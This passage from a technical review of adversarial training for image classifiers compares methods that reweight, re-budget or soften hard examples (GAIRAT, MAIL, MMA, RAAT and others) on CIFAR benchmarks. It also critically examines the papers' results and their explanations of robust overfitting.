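In the WideResNet tests by Wang and colleagues, MART reached 51.40% accuracy under AutoAttack, 2.9 points more than ordinary adversarial training but 2.0 points less than TRADES. MART's weights may contribute little to this result, because MART also changes the rest of the loss. The GAIRAT team found that replacing MART's weights on the divergence with GAIRAT's made little difference to accuracy under PGD.

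### Probabilistic margins

Wang and colleagues kept GAIRAT's aim but replaced its measure. They objected that κ takes only a few values and depends on the path of the attack. The group with κ = 10 mixes images that are truly robust with others that PGD merely failed to break. Their alternative is the probabilistic margin:

PM = probability of the correct class − highest probability of any other class.

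It ranges from −1 to 1, and is 0 on the decision boundary. They usually compute it on the attacked image. Their method, MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning), then sets

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(a · (PM − b)))

and rescales the weights so that they average 1. The constant b is the margin at which the weight is 0.5 before rescaling, and a controls how steeply it falls. When they added MAIL to ordinary adversarial training they used a = 10 and b = −0.5, and for TRADES they used a = 2 and b = 0. The resulting weights, before rescaling, are very different:

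| PM of the attacked image | Weight with ordinary adversarial training | Weight with TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00002 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| −0.9 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

The version for ordinary adversarial training does not really favour examples near the boundary. It gives an attacked image exactly on the boundary less than a hundredth of the weight it gives one that the network confidently misclassifies.

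PM also still has the main weakness of κ. It does not depend on the path between the original and the attacked image, but it does depend on where PGD ends up, so a failed attack still looks like a large margin. Like the logit margin, PM changes when the scores are rescaled.

The next table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-32-10, averaged over five runs. The last column is the difference, in percentage points, between accuracy under 100-step PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack.

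| Method | Standard accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87.80% | 49.43% | 48.46% | 1.0 |
| GAIRAT | 86.30% | 58.74% | 40.30% | 18.4 |
| MAIL with ordinary adversarial training | 84.83% | 58.86% | 47.10% | 11.8 |
| MART | 84.76% | 55.61% | 51.40% | 4.2 |
| TRADES | 86.36% | 54.88% | 53.40% | 1.5 |
| MAIL with TRADES | 84.00% | 57.40% | 53.90% | 3.5 |

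The two methods with extreme weights have by far the largest differences, and both are less robust under AutoAttack than training with equal weights. On a ResNet-18, MAIL's weights also lowered MART's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.40% to 47.20%, although these weights were as mild as the ones MAIL used for TRADES.

Only the combination with TRADES improved robustness, by 2.5 points on the ResNet-18 and 0.5 on the WideResNet, and it lowered standard accuracy by more than two points on each. The gain was larger on the smaller network, as expected from the capacity argument, but two networks are weak evidence. Raising β in TRADES also increases robustness and lowers standard accuracy, so a fair test would compare the two methods at equal standard accuracy.

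Other researchers later found a similar result. In *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024) trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with each method. Their MAIL result is close to that of the version built on ordinary adversarial training.

| Method | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 56.32% | 51.92% | 61.05% |
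| TRADES | 56.30% | 53.07% | 61.15% |
| MART | 58.10% | 51.11% | 58.91% |
| MAIL | 60.49% | 47.11% | 59.25% |

SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone, is weaker than PGD against every method in the table except MAIL. MART and MAIL score below ordinary adversarial training under SPSA and AutoAttack, but above it under PGD. MART's earlier advantage under AutoAttack has disappeared, perhaps because Fakorede and colleagues compared it with a stronger model from ordinary adversarial training. The advantage returned on Tiny ImageNet, where a ResNet-18 scored 19.18% with MART, 17.91% with ordinary adversarial training and 17.42% with MAIL.

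### Weights for an attacker who chooses the targets

Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, justify unequal weights without appealing to capacity. Ordinary adversarial training assumes that the adversary attacks all inputs equally, but a real attacker may prefer the vulnerable ones. They therefore multiply the loss on each attacked image by

exp(−α · margin),

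where the margin is the same difference in probabilities that MAIL later used. With α = 1, the largest possible weight is about 7.4 times the smallest. They describe the weights as learnable, but the weights have no parameters of their own to learn. They follow from the network's current predictions and change as it trains.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained in the standard way had a robust accuracy of 53.38% when the attacker treated all images equally and 19.78% when the attacker concentrated on vulnerable ones. The weights raised these accuracies to 54.10% and 23.62%. The first gain is too small to mean much. The attack was probably weaker than AutoAttack, since 53.38% and 54.10% are both well above the 48.10% that a TRADES ResNet-18 kept under AutoAttack in tests by Wang and colleagues. GAIRAT's results show how misleading a weaker attack can be for a method with unequal weights.

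The second gain differs from what robust accuracy measures. Robust accuracy already counts every vulnerable test image as an error, but it gives all images equal weight. Giving vulnerable images extra weight makes sense if they will appear more often in use than in the test set. An attacker who could choose any image would submit a vulnerable one every time, and no weighting of the training loss would help much against that.

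### Saving computation

Training can also devote more computing time to examples near the boundary. Ten-step PGD increases the computation needed for training roughly tenfold, and much of it goes into attacking images whose predictions will not change. *BulletTrain* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number of attack steps for some images but does not change the weights in the loss.

The researchers first used MNIST to test which images need to be attacked during training. They used the network's current predictions to sort each batch into misclassified, non-robust and robust images, then trained without attacking one of these groups. Attacking every image with seven steps gave a robust accuracy of 90.6%. Without attacks on the non-robust images, robust accuracy never exceeded 40%. Skipping attacks on the robust images lowered it by at least 1.4 points from the baseline. Skipping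 attacks on the misclassified images did not lower it, and the best result was one point above the baseline.

The last finding conflicts with the experiment behind MART, in which leaving misclassified images unperturbed greatly reduced robustness. However, MART's researchers fixed the set of misclassified images in advance, while BulletTrain updates the set as the network learns. An image that BulletTrain leaves unperturbed early in training will be attacked once the network classifies it correctly.

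Finding out which images are robust normally requires the attack that BulletTrain is designed to avoid, so it uses the variance of the predicted class probabilities instead. This variance is high when one class has most of the probability, and the correctly classified images with the highest variance are treated as robust. The number of images in this group depends on the network's robust accuracy in recent batches, reduced by a fifth as a precaution. In the main CIFAR-10 test, presumed robust images got two attack steps, misclassified images got none, and the rest got ten. The two steps are large enough to use the whole perturbation budget, so the attack on presumed robust images is cruder but can still change them as much as the ten-step attack can.

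On average, 28% of the images got ten steps, 54% got two and 18% got none. Counting the update of the network as one more step, the cost per image was

0.28 × 10 + 0.54 × 2 + 0.18 × 0 + 1 = 4.9 steps,

down from 11. In practice, TRADES ran 2.2 times as fast, which cuts the original 45 hours to about 20. Standard accuracy rose from 84.92% to 85.89%, and accuracy under twenty-step PGD fell slightly, from 56.61% to 56.35%. Giving the presumed robust images no attack steps at all saved more time but lowered the second figure to 52.10%. So even images that look safe need some attention, which is a further reason to doubt GAIRAT's near-zero weights.

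BulletTrain nearly halved MART's training time and raised its accuracy from 84.17% to 86.60% on unaltered images and from 57.39% to 58.74% under PGD. It did so even though it left misclassified images unperturbed, and MART was designed to emphasise those images. Hua and colleagues also ran PGD with 100 and 1,000 steps on TRADES, and found almost no difference between the versions with and without BulletTrain. This check is weaker than AutoAttack would be, because longer PGD attacks did not reveal GAIRAT's weakness. But BulletTrain gives every image the same weight in the loss, so it lacks the feature that most likely caused that weakness.

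A simpler scheme from December 2025 attacks only a quarter of each batch. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (Ye, Wang and Bhandare, 2025) draws these images at random, with probability proportional to 1/|logit margin|, so an image with a logit margin of 0.1 is 50 times as likely to be drawn as one with a margin of 5. Confidently misclassified images are unlikely to be drawn, whereas GAIRAT would give them the most weight. The training loss adds the average loss on the attacked images to an ordinary loss over the whole batch.

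| Training on CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 89.27% | 11.55% |
| Attack on all images | 78.73% | 38.02% |
| Attack on a random quarter | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| Attack on a quarter chosen by logit margin | 79.32% | 40.25% |

Attacking only images chosen by logit margin appears to work much better than attacking a random selection, and slightly better than attacking every image, but the baselines are hard to trust. The ResNet-18 trained with attacks on every image is about 11 points less robust than the one Wang and colleagues trained, and the network without any adversarial training should have an accuracy near zero under PGD. Attacking a random quarter of the images should also have given a higher standard accuracy than attacking all of them, since most of the training images were unaltered. Ye and colleagues name AutoAttack as one of their tests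 but report only PGD results. They also describe the saving in training time as nearly a factor of two, but training took 199 minutes instead of 256, a reduction of 22%.

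## Using smaller perturbations for examples near the boundary

Ordinary adversarial training uses the same perturbation budget for every image. A cat that looks a little like a dog gets the same 8/255 as an unmistakable cat, so the network is trained to keep its boundary at least that far from both. Several methods assume that this requirement is too strict for images near another class, and that enforcing it lowers standard accuracy. They therefore perturb these images less, unlike GAIRAT, which gives them more weight.

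No classifier can be both accurate and robust on the narrow stripes, but training with smaller perturbations can still improve standard accuracy there. Suppose that each input's training budget is slightly smaller than its distance to the nearest edge. The classifier that follows the stripes then has 100% standard accuracy and makes no training errors, even under attacks within these budgets. An adversary with the full budget can still change every one of its predictions, so the smaller budgets improve accuracy only by no longer requiring robustness where it conflicts with accuracy.

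It is less clear that natural images have this problem. In Yang and colleagues' measurements, the CIFAR-10 classes are far enough apart for a boundary to stay at least the full perturbation budget away from the images on both sides. The full budget is too strict only if perturbations of that size change what some images show, or if the network cannot learn such a sharp boundary from the available data. Judgements from Bartoldson and colleagues' raters suggest that the perturbations change what several per cent of test images show.

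### Adjusting the budget image by image

Balaji and colleagues proposed instance-adaptive adversarial training in 2019. It stores a training budget for each image and updates it as training proceeds:

- If the network withstands an attack slightly larger than the stored budget, the budget grows by one step.
- If it withstands only an attack of the stored size, the budget stays the same.
- If it fails at that size too, the budget shrinks by one step.

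The method then averages the result with the old value, so budgets change slowly. If the boundary stayed fixed, each budget would settle near the image's margin. In the earlier linear example, input B has a margin of 0.02, so its budget would end up at about 5/255. The budget of the misclassified input C would shrink to zero.

Customised adversarial training, which Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2020, starts every image with a perturbation budget of zero. It raises each image's budget in small steps, up to a common maximum, as long as the network still classifies the perturbed image correctly. As the budget grows, the method also moves more of the label's probability from the correct class to the others.

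Both methods create a feedback loop, because the network's current margin sets the budget and the budget affects the margin. An image that is difficult early in training gets a small budget, so training on it does little to widen its margin. The budget can grow later only if training on other images, or on this image's small perturbations, moves the boundary away.

### Max-margin training

Ding and colleagues (2020) gave a theoretical reason for matching the perturbation to the margin. Their method, MMA training, tries to increase margins directly. For each correctly classified image it minimises

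max(0, d_max − margin),

which rewards a wider margin until it reaches a preset limit, d_max. Misclassified images get an ordinary loss without any perturbation.

A deep network's margin has no formula to differentiate, but the team proved that training doesn't need one. Let δ* be the smallest perturbation that takes the image x to the decision boundary, and let g be the highest wrong score minus the correct score. At x + δ*, g is zero. If g is smooth there and no other perturbation is equally small, then

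gradient of the margin = −(gradient of g at x + δ*) / (dual norm of g's slope with respect to the input),

where both gradients are with respect to the network's parameters and δ* is held fixed. The divisor is a positive number. A small training step that lowers g at x + δ* therefore also widens the margin.

Input A in the linear example has a margin of 0.10, and its smallest successful perturbation moves it to (0.5, 0.5), where the score is 0. Raising the constant b by 0.07 raises the score there to 0.07. Each unit of perturbation lowers the score by at most 7, so the adversary now has to move the input 0.07/7 = 0.01 farther, and the margin becomes 0.11.

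With a fixed perturbation budget, lowering the loss does not necessarily widen the margin. Adversarial training increases a lower bound on the margin if the budget is smaller than the margin, but only an upper bound if the budget is larger. For an image with a margin of 0.02 and a budget of 0.031, training can lower the loss at 0.031 while leaving the boundary at 0.02. Full-size perturbations could therefore be inefficient for the images that most need a wider margin. This is not a general rule, since ordinary adversarial training widens margins considerably in practice.

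MMA approximates δ* by running PGD and then searching along the resulting direction for the point where the prediction changes. The limit d_max can exceed 8/255, so images with wide margins may get larger perturbations than in ordinary adversarial training.

### Stopping the attack early

Friendly adversarial training, which Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, needs no stored budgets. It runs PGD but stops soon after the network first misclassifies the perturbed image. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, by largely the same team, gives the objective behind this rule. Ordinary adversarial training looks for the allowed image with the highest loss. Friendly training looks for the one with the lowest loss among the allowed images that the network misclassifies by some minimum amount. If the attack finds no misclassified image, training uses the attack's final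 image.

In practice, a number τ sets how many extra steps PGD takes after the first error. With steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, the inputs from the linear example get these perturbations:

| Input | Ordinary training | Friendly, τ = 0 | Friendly, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct and robust | 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| B, correct and non-robust | 8/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
| C, misclassified | 8/255 | 0 | 2/255 |

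The GAIRAT paper tests the method on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-32-10. PGD+, the stronger of the paper's two attacks, runs 40 steps from each of five random starting points.

| Network | Standard accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training, best epoch | 86.92% | 51.96% | 51.28% |
| Friendly, best epoch | 89.16% | 51.24% | 46.14% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, last epoch | 86.62% | 46.73% | 46.08% |
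| Friendly, last epoch | 88.18% | 46.79% | 45.80% |

At the best epoch, friendly training has 2.2 points more standard accuracy than ordinary adversarial training. Its robust accuracy is only 0.7 points lower under the weaker attack, but 5.1 points lower under PGD+. By the last epoch the gap under PGD+ has nearly disappeared, because robust overfitting has lowered the robust accuracy of ordinary adversarial training by about five points. The original comparison used only the last epoch, which made friendly training look better than it does against a network saved at its best epoch.

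The friendly network's accuracy under the two attacks also differs much more at its best epoch than at its last. If the team chose the best epoch by accuracy under the weaker attack, they may have picked an epoch when that attack worked unusually badly.

The comparison also lacks a control trained with a smaller perturbation budget for all images. Tsipras and colleagues showed experimentally that a smaller budget raises standard accuracy too. Friendly training is useful only if it loses less robustness than a uniform reduction that gives the same standard accuracy.

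### Excessive margin

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) kept the full perturbation budget but argued that adversarial training moves the boundary farther than the budget requires in some directions. They called this surplus "excessive margin" and attributed part of the accuracy loss to it. This fits the earlier finding by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues that adversarial training widened margins most at high frequencies, where the boundary was already farther away than the budget allowed the adversary to move an example.

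Their method, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), limits the surplus with an extra example for each image. If an attack changes the image x by r, then

helper example = x + 2r,

and its label is the class that an ordinary network predicts for x + r. Suppose the attack pushes a cat towards "dog", and the ordinary network is fooled. Training then asks for "cat" at x + r and "dog" at x + 2r, so the boundary should lie between one and two budgets away. If the ordinary network isn't fooled, the helper gets the label "cat" as well, which pushes the boundary outwards instead of limiting it.

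Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, collected AutoAttack results for several of these methods on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18:

| Method | Images near the boundary get | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | the same treatment | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| GAIRAT | more weight | 58.43% | 17.54% |
| MAIL | more weight | 60.74% | 22.44% |
| MMA | smaller perturbations | 60.60% | 18.40% |
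| HAT | a limit on the margin | 59.19% | 23.75% |

All four alternatives have higher standard accuracy and lower robust accuracy than ordinary adversarial training, although two of them treat images near the boundary in the opposite way from MMA. HAT loses the least robust accuracy relative to its gain in standard accuracy, with a loss of 1.3 points and a gain of 2.6. The comparison is rough because the team trained only the first network in the table, took the other scores from earlier papers, and listed the same two scores for MMA under another architecture too.

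### Whether perturbing these examples matters

*Robust Alignment* also tests whether perturbation size near the boundary affects robustness. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and left misclassified images unperturbed, as MMA does. They defined boundary samples as correctly classified images whose predicted class could be changed by an attack of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget. In separate runs, they cut the perturbation to 0.8/255 or to zero, either for the boundary samples or for all the other correctly classified images.

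Changing the size of the perturbations on samples near the boundary hardly affected robustness, and a suitable size improved standard accuracy. Reducing the perturbations on the other samples made the network much less robust. The team concluded that large perturbations near the boundary make it more complex without making the network more robust.

The paper shows these results only as curves, and a simpler explanation for them is that the groups differ greatly in size. The paper's standard ResNet-18 classifies 82.92% of unaltered test images correctly and 51.81% under ten-step PGD, so about 31% are correctly classified but non-robust. If their margins are spread evenly between 0 and 8/255, only about 3% of all images have a margin below 0.8/255. Changing the perturbation on so few images could hardly affect overall robustness, whereas the other group contains most of the training set. A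 better control would reduce the perturbation on an equally large random sample of the other images, as MART's researchers did in their experiment.

The result also applies only to images extremely close to the boundary. In Hua and colleagues' MNIST experiment, leaving all non-robust images unattacked greatly reduced robustness. Most non-robust images have margins larger than a tenth of the budget, so they would count as non-boundary images in the new experiment. The two findings are therefore compatible, and neither supports using much smaller perturbations for all non-robust images.

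### The Robust Alignment method

Wang and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy as a mismatch between changes in the input and changes inside the network. A network should give a perturbed image the same label, but they argue that its internal representation should still change with the perturbation. Their ideal, Robust Alignment, requires this at every layer h:

h(x + μ · δ) − h(x) = μ · (h(x + δ) − h(x)), for every μ between 0 and 1.

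Going halfway to the attacked image should therefore change each layer's output half as much as going all the way. The team treats this as a guiding idea because they cannot use it directly as a training loss.

The training method, RAAT, has two parts. It limits the perturbation on boundary samples to 0.8/255 and uses the full 8/255 on images farther away. It also adds a penalty based on two randomly cropped or flipped versions of each image, x₁ and x₂:

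1. Attack both versions to get x₁′ and x₂′.
2. Blend the attacked versions into β · x₁′ + (1 − β) · x₂′, with a random β between 0 and 1.
3. Penalise the difference between the network's probabilities for this blend and the blend β · p(x₁) + (1 − β) · p(x₂) of its probabilities for the unattacked versions.

The paper proves that the penalty discourages curvature in the network's output, but the proof lets the perturbation size shrink to zero. In that limit, the theorem reduces to a known result about blending unattacked images, and it gives little reason to expect robustness at 8/255. The penalty in the theorem also contains only second and higher derivatives, so it is zero for a linear function, however small the function's margins are.

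The table gives results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. Consistency regularisation is an earlier method that penalises differences between the predictions for two attacked versions of an image.

| Method | ResNet-18, standard | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-28-10, standard | WideResNet-28-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% | 87.49% | 50.96% |
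| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | 85.35% | 51.88% |
| Consistency regularisation | 83.42% | 47.72% | 86.90% | 50.83% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 87.54% | 51.76% |

On the ResNet-18, RAAT improves on ordinary adversarial training by 0.8 points in standard accuracy and 1.2 points in accuracy under AutoAttack. The gain in robust accuracy was 2.7 points under ten-step PGD, so more than half of it disappears under AutoAttack, which is the stronger test. On the WideResNet, RAAT hardly changes standard accuracy and raises robust accuracy by 0.8 points.

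The team also added RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger recent training method, using a PreActResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, this raised standard accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. On CIFAR-100, standard accuracy rose from 56.13% to 56.92% and AutoAttack accuracy from 27.60% to 28.08%. Unlike MMA and friendly training, RAAT improved standard accuracy without reducing robust accuracy in these tests, though the gains are small.

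It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the smaller perturbations. On the ResNet-18, RAAT is only 0.3 and 0.2 points better than consistency regularisation, about as much as results vary between runs. Wang and colleagues report that each part of RAAT helps on its own, but again show this only in a plot.

As written in the paper, RAAT's loss also uses the smaller perturbation on every image the network misclassifies without an attack. At 83% standard accuracy, these images make up about 17% of the test set, compared with roughly 3% for the boundary samples. The gain from smaller perturbations may therefore come mostly from misclassified images.

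### Larger budgets for hard and rare classes

Some classes are much less robust than others, and researchers who want to even this out have tried enlarging the budget for the hard ones. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, combine such budgets with class weights and with labels adjusted for each class. After each epoch they update a class's budget as follows:

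new budget = old budget · exp(2 · (Δ − 0.04)).

An attack raises the loss more for some classes than for others. Each epoch adds to a class's Δ 0.2 times the amount by which its rise in loss exceeds the average rise. The perturbation budget must stay between 0.98 and 2 times the usual 8/255, so hard classes can get up to 16/255 while easy ones lose at most 2%. If Δ starts at zero and a class's rise stays 0.2 above the average, its budget reaches the upper limit in the fifth of 300 epochs.

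For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the team reports these accuracies under AutoAttack, with a test budget of 8/255 for every class:

| Method | Average over classes | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted labels | 50.25% | 31.00% |
| Adjusted labels and class weights | 49.96% | 31.80% |
| Adjusted labels, class weights and class budgets | 49.17% | 35.00% |

With the budgets added, the model correctly classifies 32 more of the worst class's 1,000 test images but 79 fewer images across the whole test set. If the same class was worst with and without the budgets, the model gets about 111 fewer images right in the other nine classes. Zhao and colleagues give no standard accuracy for the versions with weights or budgets, so it's unclear whether the larger perturbations also made unaltered images harder to classify.

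Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, give larger budgets to rare classes instead of hard ones. If the most common class has K times as many training images as class y, the training budget for y is

(1 − α) · ε + α · ε · √(log K) / (average of √(log K) over the training images).

The average budget over all training images stays at ε, the usual 8/255, and α sets how much the budget varies between classes. For example, if each of ten classes is smaller than the last by a constant factor, and the largest has 50 times as many images as the smallest, then α = 0.5 gives the largest class a budget of 4/255 and the smallest about 16/255.

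The reasoning follows from the Gaussian example with unequal classes, where the best boundary lies nearer to the rare class. Suppose the means are at −1 and +1, the spread is 0.4, and one class is four times as common as the other. With a training budget of 0.2 for both classes, the best boundary is 0.14 from the midpoint, toward the rare class's mean. Raising the rare class's budget to about 0.56 moves the boundary back to the midpoint. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear classifiers when the common class's budget is small enough.

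Adding the method to ordinary adversarial training raised standard accuracy on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 from 58.25% to 61.59%. On an unbalanced CIFAR-100, accuracy under twenty-step PGD rose from 13.28% to 16.32% for the rarest 80% of classes. The method also increases every budget gradually from zero early in training, so the class-specific budgets may not account for all of the gain.

If cats are a hard class, class budgets enlarge the perturbation on an image of a cat that looks like a dog, whereas MMA shrinks it because the image has a small margin. Unequal class budgets are meant to help the weaker class by moving the boundary towards its neighbour, at the neighbour's expense. Using smaller perturbations on both sides pushes the boundary less from each direction, which mainly helps standard accuracy.

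### Which budget to use for testing

A model trained with smaller budgets should still be tested with the full budget, because the test budget describes what the adversary can do. An attacker has no reason to use a smaller perturbation on an image near the boundary, which is the easiest kind to attack. RAAT and both class-budget methods were tested this way, with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 regardless of the training budget.

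Testing each image at its own training budget would be circular, because instance-adaptive training keeps that budget close to the network's margin. Most correctly classified images would pass almost automatically.

A smaller perturbation limit makes sense for images that the full perturbation turns into something else, like those that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid. But people have to choose these exceptions by looking at the images, because choosing them by the network's margin would give a less robust network an easier test.

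Combining standard and robust accuracy into one score can also hide a loss of robustness. Wang and colleagues rank methods partly by the plain average of the two. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 without adversarial training had 75.17% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, which average 37.6. GAIRAT averages 38.0 and MMA 39.5 in the comparison above, barely higher than the undefended network. Wang and colleagues also use the harmonic mean, which is zero if either accuracy is zero.

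Reporting robust accuracy at several budgets, as Ding and colleagues did for MMA, is more informative than reporting it at one. A network trained with smaller perturbations might be more robust at 4/255 than one trained with larger perturbations, but less robust at 8/255, and someone who expects only weak attacks could reasonably prefer it. Taking the same measurements on networks trained with smaller uniform budgets would show whether choosing a budget for each image has any advantage over reducing it for all images.

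## Removing or softening hard examples

GAIRAT gives the most weight to images that are hard for the network. If a network can learn those images only by memorising them, training should instead remove them or soften their labels. The argument for this starts from robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy late in adversarial training.

### What happens late in training

On CIFAR-10 the decline begins shortly after the learning rate first drops, at epoch 100 of 200. Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on other images and with other budgets, using a ten-step PGD attack:

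| Images | Norm and budget | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Maximum, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 0.5 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Maximum, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | Maximum, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Neither lowering the learning rate more smoothly nor changing the size of the network prevented the decline. TRADES also overfitted, and its robust error on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which saves the network as it was at its best epoch. With early stopping, ordinary adversarial training matched the 43.4% robust error reported in the TRADES paper. Of the other remedies the team tried, only training on extra unlabelled images beat early stopping, and only at certain epochs.

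Liu and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 training images into ten groups by difficulty, measured as average loss under attack, to see which images the network learns during the decline. The loss on the easiest group fell early. Late in training, the loss fell fastest on the hard groups, while robust test error was rising. This timing suggests that learning the hard images may increase robust test error, but the drop in learning rate could have caused both changes.

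In a more direct test, the team trained separate networks on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random and 10,000 hardest images, with equal numbers from each class. The network trained on random images overfit, but the one trained on the easiest images did not. The network trained on the hardest images never did much better than chance (10%) on attacked test images, whichever optimiser the team used. Ordinary training on the hard images still produced a useful classifier, so most of their labels can't be wrong.

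### Why fitting hard examples can do damage

Liu and colleagues explain the result with a linear classifier and two Gaussian classes. Each class mean lies a distance r from the midpoint between them, and hard examples come from a version of the task with a smaller r. When there are far more features than examples, adversarial training converges to the classifier with the widest margin on the training data. Hard examples have less signal for the same amount of noise, so a classifier trained on them alone has a higher robust error.

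The theorem compares training sets of equal size. It therefore shows that hard examples are worse than easy ones, but not that adding them to easy ones is harmful. The same model can answer that question too. Take 10,000 features with noise of standard deviation 1, a Euclidean budget of 1, and r equal to 10 for easy examples and 5 for hard ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the robust errors are roughly as follows:

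| Training examples | Classifier | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | Widest margin | 0.3% |
| 100 hard | Widest margin | 5.4% |
| 100 easy and 100 hard | Widest margin | 0.5% |
| 100 easy and 100 hard | Simple average of the examples | 0.2% |

The hard examples contain useful information, since adding them improves the simple average. But the widest-margin classifier has to fit every example equally well, so it relies about twice as much on each hard example as on each easy one and picks up more of the hard examples' noise.

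This is consistent with another of the team's experiments, which added CIFAR-10 images to the training set from easiest to hardest. The extra images improved robustness, but only with early stopping. The harm seems to come from fitting hard images too closely rather than from including them.

For general networks, the team proved that fitting harder examples requires a function that changes more steeply. At a budget of 8/255, their estimated upper bound on this steepness was 39 times higher in networks trained on the hardest images than in those trained on the easiest. This supports the theorem only loosely, because the theorem gives a lower bound on steepness rather than an upper one.

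### Memorised labels

Networks can memorise attacked images even when the labels are meaningless. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label. A network trained with TRADES still reached nearly 100% accuracy on the attacked training images, while one trained with ordinary adversarial training failed to learn them at all.

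Both methods used the same architecture, so network size cannot explain the difference. TRADES has a separate loss on unaltered images, so the network can memorise those first and then extend each answer to the attacked versions. Ordinary adversarial training has to fit the attacked images from the start. A small change in the network's parameters can then change the worst perturbation abruptly, which makes the training gradients unstable. Ordinary adversarial training also memorised the random labels when the researchers started with the loss on unaltered images and gradually replaced it with the loss on attacked ones.

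Dong and colleagues think that robust overfitting comes from memorising labels that are too certain. A training label normally gives the correct class a probability of 1. If an image is already near the boundary, this may be unreasonable for its attacked version. They offer two pieces of evidence:

- Robust overfitting disappeared when the perturbation budget was small.
- Two networks trained from different random starts largely agreed on which images were hard. Their rank correlation of 0.85 means that they put about 92% of all pairs of images in the same order.

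The first finding fits the explanation well. The second shows that difficulty depends on the data, but it would also hold if the images were correctly labeled and merely unusual.

Their remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each unaltered image. Training then penalises the network if its prediction for the attacked image moves far from this average. They compared it with label smoothing, which takes a little probability from the correct class and shares it among the others, and with two other remedies. Self-adaptive training replaces labels with a blend of the label and past predictions. In co-teaching, two networks select training images for each other and leave out those likely to have wrong labels. The results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

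| Method | Standard accuracy, best epoch | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 83.75% | 47.74% | 41.84% |
| Label smoothing | 82.68% | 49.02% | 44.39% |
| Co-teaching | 81.94% | 49.60% | 48.49% |
| Self-adaptive training | 82.81% | 50.21% | 49.73% |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.35% | 50.59% | 49.62% |

All four remedies improved robustness over the best epoch of ordinary training, so they do more than early stopping. They also lowered standard accuracy by one to two points.

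Memorisation is not always harmful, at least in theory. Shi, Liu and Cao prove in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) that large networks can fit the attacked training set almost perfectly and still be robust on new data. The result holds when the data are good, the classes are well separated and the perturbation size is suitable. The proof establishes that such networks exist but does not show that training finds them.

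### Why perturbations make hard examples harder

Lee and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes hard examples disproportionately hard. They measure difficulty by the size of the training gradient, which for a linear classifier with weights of length 1 is

(1 − σ(s)) · (length of x).

Here s is the example's distance from the boundary, negative if the classifier gets the example wrong, and σ is the logistic function, which turns s into the probability of the correct class. An attack reduces s by the budget. By the theorem, this widens the gap between a hard example and an easy one if the hard one is correctly classified and the budget is less than the average of their two distances.

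The table shows the effect of a budget of 0.5, with inputs of length 1. The last row lies outside the theorem.

| Example | s | Gradient without attack | Gradient under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.011 |
| Hard | 1 | 0.269 | 0.378 | 0.109 |
| Confidently misclassified | −5 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.003 |

The hard example's gradient grows ten times as much as the easy one's in absolute terms. The easy one's grows more in proportion (63%, compared with 40%), so the result depends on measuring growth as a difference rather than a ratio.

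More seriously, the theorem and the experiments define a hard example differently. In the theorem it is a correctly classified example close to the boundary, but in most of the experiments it is an image the network often misclassified during training. Many such images are on the wrong side of the boundary for long periods, where an attack may add very little to the gradient.

The measurements on CIFAR-10 still support the general idea. Lee and colleagues compared the error on the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest images, measured as the distance between the predicted probabilities and the label. As the training budget rose from 0 to 8/255, the error grew substantially for the hard images and barely changed for the easy ones.

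### A model with a memorisation feature

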